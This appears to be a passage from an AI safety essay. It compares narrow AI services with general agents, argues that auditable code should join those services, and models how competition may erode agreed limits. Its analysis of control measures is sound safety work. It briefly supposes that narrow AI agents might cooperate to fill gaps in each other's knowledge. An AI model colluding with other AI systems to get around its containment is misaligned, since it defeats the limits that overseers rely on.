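Services have also become less separate than they could have been, because developers now often adapt one general model to many tasks. A service may therefore have narrow instructions but very broad knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using a general but non-agentic AI to produce training data for narrow ones. A narrow AI could then be superhuman at chemistry while knowing little about hacking or persuasion. But if the narrow AIs were agents, they might cooperate and make up for the gaps in each other's knowledge.

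Even so, services have an advantage over a single agent, because someone has to write the code that joins them. Other people can read that code, record what it does and limit the resources it uses, which is much harder with a goal hidden in a neural network. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) similarly assigns actions such as searching or using tools to separate code that people can audit. This helps only if the limits apply to the whole system, not just to each service.

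### Competition

A developer that accepts limits may lose business to one that does not. Hubinger's overview describes this as a potentially major concern about STEM AI and other narrow systems, depending on whether general AI is practical and economically necessary. Bengio and his colleagues give a reason to expect that it often will be: AI systems learn better from a wide variety of subjects because knowledge of one helps with another.

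Suppose that five companies adopt a limit and each has a 10% chance of abandoning it in any year. The chance that at least one does so in the first year is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

and over three years it is about 79%. The companies' decisions would probably not be independent, since each would be under more pressure once a rival had given up the limit.

Companies might be fairly willing to give up using AI to change scientific frameworks, since most of their products depend on accepted science. They would probably be less willing to have people approve an AI's every experiment, purchase or use of the internet, because this would slow down all their work. But requiring approval would do more to prevent an AI from acting on a harmful goal than confining it to normal science would.

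Bengio and his colleagues say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties. Limits on what an AI system can use would also be easier to write into law than limits on the kind of science it does. Inspectors could check which laboratories, bank accounts and networks the system can use, but they would need a panel of specialists to decide whether its latest theory counted as a new framework, and the specialists might well disagree.
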